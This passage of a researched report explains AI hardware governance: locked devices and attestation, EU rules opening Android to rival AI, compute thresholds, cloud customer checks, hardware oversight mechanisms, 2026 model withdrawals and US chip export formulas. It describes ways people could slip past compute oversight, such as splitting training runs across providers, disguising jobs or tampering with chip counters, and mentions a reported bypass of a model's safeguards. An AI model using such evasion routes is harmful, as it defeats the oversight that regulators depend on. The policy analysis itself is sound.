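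Software updates can also spread mistakes. In November 2023 the electric-car maker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, which left the main screens of some cars blank.

### Computers their owners can change

Most Windows PCs come with Microsoft's key and by default start only operating systems signed with an accepted key, but the owner can usually turn this check off. Macs apply Apple's checks by default, but the owner can choose a weaker setting. By default, Macs also run apps from outside the App Store if the developer has signed them and Apple has checked them for malicious software. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* calls this check notarisation.

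| Device | Who approves the operating system | How the owner can run an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple | In an app that Apple has approved |
| Android phone | The phone maker, unless the owner can unlock the phone | In an app from Google's store or elsewhere |
| Car with remote updates | The carmaker | Usually not on the driving computer |
| Windows PC or Mac | Microsoft or Apple by default, but the owner can change this | Directly |
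| Single-board computer | The owner | Directly |
| Industrial module | The company that builds it into a product | Directly, unless that company has locked it |

A single-board computer, such as the Raspberry Pi, is a small, cheap computer on one circuit board. Its owner can copy an operating system to a memory card and run it. Industrial modules are also sold unlocked, but their buyers often lock them. A company that builds Nvidia's Jetson module into a robot can permanently write a key into the chip so that the module starts only software the company has signed. A factory that buys the robot may then have no more control over it than a phone's owner has over the phone.

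Open machines still depend on their suppliers for drivers. Without a driver for the NPU, the owner has to run the model on the main processor, which is slower. But once an owner has saved an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it.

### How a device proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets a device prove to a server what software it is running. The chip contains a secret key that its maker has certified. As the device starts, it records a fingerprint of each program it loads. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The server checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with those of software it accepts.

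Apple describes similar checks for organisations that manage their employees' devices. Google recommends attestation to developers whose apps use its cloud models, so that a server can reject requests from altered apps or devices. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone uses attestation to check that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection before it sends the server any data.

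Attestation shows that a device loaded approved software, but that software may have flaws that someone has exploited since it loaded. An attacker who extracts the secret key from one chip can impersonate that device until the maker revokes the key. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways to bypass the isolation that protects models on devices.

A fingerprint of the operating system also doesn't cover weights that an app downloads later, or what people ask the model. A device that never contacts the server doesn't have to go through attestation at all, so attestation is most useful when the device needs something from the server, such as an update or access to a larger model.

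### The dispute over central control

The best argument for central control is that one company can correct a fault on millions of devices. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI had summarised its news alerts with a false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple took six weeks to respond with an update, which is slow for an error of that kind, but the update, released in late January 2025, switched off summaries for news apps on every phone that installed it. Nobody could do the same for a faulty open-weight model on people's laptops. App stores can also apply rules before an app reaches users. Google's store, for example, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results.

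But very few companies hold this control, and governments can pressure them. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to produce a version of iOS that would let the FBI try unlimited passcodes on a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI couldn't write the software itself because the phone would accept only code signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

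Companies sometimes comply with government demands. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian stores after the authorities threatened their local staff. Android owners could still install it from other sources, but iPhone owners who didn't already have it could not. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, at the request of the US attorney general. These cases concerned apps and a passcode, but a government could use the same pressure to make a company change the AI model built into all its phones.

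### Competition and repair laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest digital platforms to give competitors access to some of their features. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission decided how Google must open 11 Android features to rival AI services, free of charge. Two of these features concern models on the device, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Rivals must be able to use Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's own services. They must also be able to install their own models, run them with the same access to hardware as Google's, and share them with other apps. A third feature lets rivals work in the background as freely as Google's services do. Google allows outside apps to use Gemini Nano only while they are open on the screen, which seems hard to reconcile with this requirement unless Google's own apps follow the same rule.

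Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and a year longer to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is legally binding but that this type of procedure does not include fines. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported the challenge on 29 September. An appeal does not by itself suspend the decision.

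The think tank Bruegel (2026) supports regulation because most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls access to them. It adds that ordinary competition cases can take a decade. In July 2026, eight years after the Commission's original decision, the EU's top court upheld a €4.1 billion fine over Google's Android licensing (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). Another think tank, ITIF, argues in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that giving rivals the same access as Google's own AI has would weaken the incentive to innovate.

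Google's main objection is that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass security protections, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. The risk is real, because one feature lets an assistant operate other apps as if it were the user. The Commission partly accepted the objection, so Google may require rivals to obtain a certificate before using five of the features, including that one.

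Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google would help to certify its own competitors and could temporarily suspend them. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits. A rival could install its model without a certificate, because the two features for on-device models are not among the five that require one. It would need a certificate before its assistant could act inside other apps.

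The decision therefore mainly benefits rival AI companies. Owners get more assistants to choose from and must consent to each one's access, but the decision doesn't let them replace the operating system. The DMA has also opened iPhones in the EU to other app stores. Apple still checks the apps they offer, and Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission is investigating that process.

Repair laws give owners some further rights. Since 31 July 2026, EU countries have had to apply a directive that bars makers of phones and some other goods from using software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. Oregon and Colorado restrict parts pairing, in which a phone rejects or limits a replacement part until the phone's maker approves it. If a maker issues system updates for a phone, EU design rules also require it to keep them free for at least five years after it stops selling the model. That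 makes phones last longer, but owners still depend on the maker to sign the software.

None of these laws requires a maker to unlock a phone's start-up code. In the United States, a copyright exemption that runs until October 2027 lets owners break the locks on their own phones to run other apps, but manufacturers don't have to help them.

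## Oversight of training and of data centres

Outside bodies would struggle to tell what a million phones are computing. A large training run is easier to find because it takes place in buildings that draw as much power as a town and contain chips from a handful of suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a better point for oversight than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable (someone can deny access to it), quantifiable, and made by very few suppliers.

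### A cluster and a million phones

A million phones at 35 TOPS each have the same nominal speed as about 18,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 18,000 H100s would draw about 23 megawatts before cooling.

| Property | 18,000 H100s in one building | A million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Needs permits, cooling and a large grid connection | Each draws a few watts, in a different place |
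| Excludable | The owner can cut off a customer or the power | A phone maker can block some software, but the phones belong to a million people |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed | Sales figures give the total, but not how much of it people use for AI |
| Few suppliers | Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them | TSMC also makes the fastest phone chips, but many companies can make slower ones |

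Even training clusters can be hard to oversee. Sastry and colleagues note that a government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's Inner Mongolia site is four times its lowest. An outside body that finds a data centre still needs reports from the owner to learn which models are trained there, and those reports could expose customers' private work.

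The clearest advantage of overseeing chips rather than algorithms is that people can be denied the use of a chip. The US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s because anyone who had read the method could use it. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and its owner can disconnect it.

The supply chain remains concentrated, though less so at the design stage. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90 percent. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 65 percent of all AI compute sold, because Google and others were designing more of their own chips. TSMC still makes most of those chips.

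Phones depend on some of these suppliers too, but governments can make little use of that, because limiting fast phone chips would affect hundreds of millions of buyers who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues don't expect phones to train or run the most powerful models, and they recommend leaving small-scale compute out of any controls. They accept that this leaves a gap, because developers can compress a large model until it runs on much cheaper hardware.

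Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need to combine rules on how people use AI with rules on how it is developed. They give two reasons why regulating only use, as governments do with most products, would not prevent the worst harms. Running one copy of a model takes so little compute that nobody can reliably find every copy. The harm can also spread far beyond the place where someone used the model, for example if the user shares a pathogen design that the model produced.

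### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual formula, 6 × weights × training word-pieces, which gave the earlier figure of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-weight model. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on the same 15 trillion word-pieces, would need 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

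The formula leaves out the computation that relates the word-pieces in a passage to each other. For the smaller model, this adds about 4 percent if the passages are 8,000 word-pieces long. Mixture-of-experts models can produce a bigger error, because the formula should count only the parameters used for each word-piece. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word-piece and was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

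| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In application since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report large training runs to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
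| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. California requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a full safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to cover both the Californian and the EU rules.

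California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. For reinforcement learning, the total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, as with INTELLECT-2.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's rules, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on developers' own figures. The US order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined speed of about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, which gave the government a second figure to compare with the developer's.

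Fixed compute thresholds cover more models as hardware improves. If one training run could use all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two and a half hours and 10²⁶ in a day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Covering that many models could overload regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer unusual.

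### What thresholds miss

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, so nobody knows whether a threshold is set at the right level. Better data and training methods also let small models outperform large ones. Her examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B, an older model from Abu Dhabi.

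That example supports Hooker's criticism less than it seems to. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer weights than Falcon, but Meta trained it on about four times as many word-pieces, so it used roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute. Another of Hooker's criticisms, that no model in use had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, is now out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used several times that much.

Her main point still holds, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Specialised models trained with very little compute can also be dangerous. Google DeepMind trained an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

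Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. But it might stop covering a model that could help someone attack a power grid once larger models appeared, even though that model would be just as dangerous as before.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as one tool among many, to be used alongside tests of what a model can do. A regulator can know a run's planned compute before it begins, but no one can test a model until it exists. This seems a good reason to use thresholds to decide which models to examine, but a poor reason to treat every model below them as safe.

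Developers can also improve a model's results without more training compute by letting it use more compute when it answers (inference compute). If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, each attempt is independent, and software can recognise a correct answer, then 100 attempts will solve it 99 percent of the time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a training-compute threshold could match one above it this way. The gains are limited, and a model as weak as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. A threshold could include inference compute, but it would then depend on how each customer used the model, which is much harder to regulate.

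This weakens thresholds on training more than oversight of data centres. A hundred attempts of 20,000 word-pieces each come to 2 million word-pieces. A phone generating 14 per second would need 40 hours to produce them, while a B200 generating 14,600 per second across many simultaneous requests would need just over two minutes. People who want to gain ability through inference therefore have a good reason to use a data centre, whose owner can see how much compute they rent.

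### Customer checks by cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the companies that own the chips can check who is training what. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing and fraud detection.

Customer checks would resemble the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. The cloud company would verify who the customer is, who owns the business and what it plans to use the chips for. The company could also keep a running total of each customer's compute without looking at the customer's code or data. If a chip sustains a thousand trillion operations per second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. A warning set at a tenth of that total would be triggered after 10,000 chips had run for about 12 days.

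Executive Order 14110 included identity checks on foreign customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses two proposals that tied such checks to compute thresholds to avoid burdening every customer: a Commerce Department rule and a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The checks would therefore miss some of the models that thresholds miss.

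A customer could also split a training run between several cloud companies, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model that used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The parts would still have to exchange updates, but methods that need fewer exchanges make the connection harder to spot. Cloud companies could detect split runs more easily if they shared customer records, but this raises questions about privacy and competition. Companies that train on their own chips, such as Google, have no outside provider to check them.

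Software can help by recognising training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was right 95 percent of the time. But when training runs are rare, most of its alerts can still be false. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 large jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 of the training runs but also 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alerts would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works against customers who disguise their jobs.

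### Twenty hardware mechanisms

Ansari reviewed proposals for overseeing AI through hardware and sorted them into 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. The table gives examples at each stage of development. Some mechanisms have a simple version and a more secure version at different stages.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, suspending a customer's access |
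| Needs engineering work | Customer checks, a register of chips, locating a chip by how quickly it replies |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve it |

The simple methods work now because they rely on ordinary equipment and records. For example, an electricity meter can easily record a load like BLOOM's training, which averaged 150 kilowatts, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But the meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

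Counting operations on the chip would give a direct measure of training compute. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could tamper with them. One proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each circuit would allow a set amount of computing and then stop the chip until a regulator renewed its licence. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for good protection against physical attack.

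To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save the weights at regular points during the run. An inspector would pick some of the intervals between these points at random, repeat the training in each, and check whether the result matched the saved weights. If a tenth of the intervals were false, repeating 44 of them would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. It is difficult to make this method both secure against a determined cheat and efficient enough for runs that use tens of thousands of chips.

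The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly among the least developed. A government can make companies on its own territory keep records and take them to court if they lie, but countries that distrust each other need evidence that remains reliable even if the chips' owner is a government trying to fake it. That owner can open the chips, study them in a specialised laboratory and replace their software. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, since nothing can be completely tamper-proof. Another obstacle is political, because few countries would buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

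Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough that a few governments could require these mechanisms, and Ansari expects this to remain true until some time between 2032 and 2036. The dates are rough, and the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work.

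The gap is also only partial. On-site inspection and power monitoring are ready and, in Ansari's own ratings, well suited to a treaty. Countries could start with them, as they did with nuclear weapons, if they agreed to let inspectors in.

### Three cases from 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that evening that it had done so. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls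 on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The withdrawal took only hours because all users reached the models through servers that Anthropic could control. The order used export-control powers over who could have access, and didn't depend on a compute threshold or any new monitoring technology.

It is less clear whether the government was right to use them. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging the decision. The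 company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that control over compute could concentrate power, and the same risk applies to control over access.

Companies can also stop their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model that writes 200 word-pieces per second would produce 7,000 more in that time. Checking an alert can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August on rules under which OpenAI stops a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The same model could write 360,000 word-pieces in those 30 minutes. OpenAI decides when to use the system, so a regulator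 would still need legal power to order a halt and a way to learn that one was necessary.

Local voters also have some control over data centres, through ballot measures. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 such measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

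Voters had this opportunity because a data centre needs land, water and a grid connection in a particular place. No town could hold a similar vote on the AI in its residents' phones. But these votes concern where companies can build, so they could slow the growth of compute without making any model safer, and a company that loses one can look for another site.

### Weights that anyone can download

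None of these controls can recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government could have ordered American websites and cloud companies to stop offering them, but people who had already downloaded the file could have kept running it. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download even the 500-gigabyte Kimi K2.6 in a little over an hour.

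Few people own a server that can run a model this large, so most would have to rent GPUs from a cloud company. Cloud companies could refuse to rent to anyone they knew was using a banned model, but they usually don't inspect what customers run. Refusing would no longer work once developers had fitted the same ability into a model small enough to run on a laptop.

### How much time oversight can buy

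Training is hard to oversee mainly because better chips and algorithms make old abilities cheaper to reproduce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a developer could reproduce an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today without passing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 1.3 to 3.3 years.

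Pilz and colleagues reply that the same progress also helps the largest developers. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with $10 million can then achieve next year what would cost $30 million today, and one with $1 billion can achieve what would cost $3 billion. The larger developer will still usually be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones. Governments that watch the few largest developers can therefore learn of dangerous abilities and prepare before they spread.

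In this simple model, the warning period could last years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would match one of the leader's abilities after 4.2 years if efficiency tripled annually, or after 2.6 years if it rose sixfold. But this calculation assumes that everyone trains from scratch. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that small developers can also get access to a large developer's model if its weights are published or stolen. Small developers can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

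The lags measured for actual models are much shorter. It takes about half a year for an open-weight model to match the best closed ones at finding and exploiting software flaws, and up to 18 months for a model running on a phone to match them on science questions. Governments may have somewhat longer than this if they learn of an ability before release. An executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the Fable directive set up voluntary vetting for up to a month before a model's release. Leading companies also keep some models private, which could give governments more time.

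Half a year is enough to fix many software flaws, especially if defenders can use the new model before attackers can. It helps much less with changes that need legislation. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to entry into force. To protect against biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would need to start that work before a model with dangerous biological skills appeared.

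Better models may not help defenders in every field. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. In such cases a government would need to delay the spread of the dangerous ability, but the EU and Californian thresholds mostly require developers to assess and report risks, and do not ban them from publishing weights.

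## How export controls separate data-centre chips from device chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train AI models. Exporters need a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China and many other countries. Phone processors, car computers and most gaming cards can usually go to China without one, unless the buyer or intended use is restricted. Entry 3A090 in the US list of controlled goods contains most of the rules that separate these two groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

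### How the rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the test in full. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is almost the same. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest figure counts. Speeds that rely on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

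Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only processing circuits made with newer, three-dimensional transistors, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old factory. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
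| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

These cut-offs apply in full only to data-centre chips. If the maker neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, 3A090 covers it only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. Even then, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception. For China, this means notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping and waiting to see whether it objects. Exports to sanctioned countries such as Russia, Belarus and Iran are not eligible, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

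### Why the rule has these parts

The original rule of October 2022 covered chips that had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The link threshold made sense because chips in large training runs constantly exchange data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the controls are meant to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance, partly by limiting the training of advanced models that could help design weapons. It says the 2022 rule came without warning because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

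Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but needed no licence because its links to other chips ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the test for link speed and made computing speed alone enough to require a licence.

BIS added performance density at the same time, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a maker divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main cut-off. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and 3A090.a would still cover it. Dividing the H100 into ten would bring each chip's TPP to 1,583, just under the lowest cut-off, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which makes training less efficient.

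The separate treatment of other chips also dates from 2023. Density alone would be a poor way to tell a phone chip from a server chip, because both use the newest transistors. A member of Congress had forwarded a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad, and BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be "as focused as possible".

### Seven chips under the formula

The table applies the formula to chips of each kind, using speeds that exclude any gain from skipping zeros. For the Jetson T5000, that speed is half the advertised 2,070 trillion operations per second. The phone's performance density assumes a processor area of 100 square millimetres.

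| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Density | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming GPU | 838 (8-bit) | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes, but a licence exception may apply |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D gaming GPU | 1,188 (4-bit) | 4,750 | 6.3 | No |
| Jetson T5000 robot computer | 1,035 (4-bit) | 4,140 | – | No |
| Axelera Metis industrial chip | 210 (8-bit) | 1,680 | – | No |
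| Flagship phone NPU | 35 (8-bit) | 280 | 2.8 | No |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High car chip | 34 (8-bit) | 272 | – | No |

A phone NPU would have to become 17 times faster to reach the export-control threshold of 4,800. An H100 is 57 times faster than a phone NPU. The most common driver-assistance chips are about as far below the threshold as phone NPUs are.

The most powerful device chips are close to the cut-off. The T5000 robot computer has a TPP 14 percent below it, and its successor will probably exceed the cut-off if such computers keep improving at close to their recent rate. The TPP of the RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia designed for China, is 1 percent below the cut-off.

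For some chips, the intended market determines whether 3A090.a covers them. Metis typically draws less than 10 watts, yet its TPP is above 1,600. If Axelera marketed it for data centres, 3A090.a would cover it unless its area exceeded 284 square millimetres, about a third of an H100's. The T5000 would need an area of more than 699 square millimetres to avoid the same category. Honest companies can easily apply a test based on marketing, but marketing is a poor guide to how buyers will use a chip, since they can put gaming cards in a server.

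### What a speed limit misses

TPP measures arithmetic, but the speed at which a language model writes for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, designed for China after the 2023 rule, shows how far the two can diverge. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just below the cut-offs of 2,400 and 3.2. The H100's TPP is 6.7 times as high as the H20's.

But the H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. When running a 35-gigabyte model (70 billion weights at 4 bits each) for a single user, the H20 could write at most 114 word-pieces per second and the H100 at most 96. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because arithmetic then becomes the limit. The H20 is therefore weak for training but good for some kinds of inference, including the long reasoning that has become more important since BIS chose its measure.

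Newer chips widen the gap between arithmetic performance and usefulness for running models. The GB300's lead over the H100, for example, is far larger for running agents than for arithmetic. Two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) can have very different value to a company that runs models.

The US government has partly responded. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or chips with similar memory and link speeds, but it relented that summer. Since December 2024, a third category, 3A090.c, has covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. A typical data-centre memory stack delivers around 7, and phone memory about 0.4, so this measure separates the two kinds of hardware more cleanly than TPP does.

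### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on licences to export older data-centre chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just within these limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed with faster memory, is also within them, but the B200 exceeds both.

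Under the policy, China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as US customers, the sales must not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The US government also raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Since most of these chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing, the tariff presumably lets the government take a share of the sales.

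Exports to Chinese companies in other countries remained under stricter rules. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), mid-2026 guidance confirmed that exporters need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

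Its biggest change is to restrict the renting of chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies could previously use chips they were not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, the chips would take more than six months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several connected sites. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

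All these changes concern data centres, but a rule for chip factories can also affect devices. Since 2025, a factory that uses newer transistors has had to presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. An approved or authorised designer can overcome this presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can certify that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, while Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion, so most phone chips pass easily.

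A designer based in China can't qualify as authorised, so if it orders a large car chip from TSMC, it may have only the transistor count to rely on. The November rule further narrows the options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Designers elsewhere have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from April.

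### AI modules in military drones

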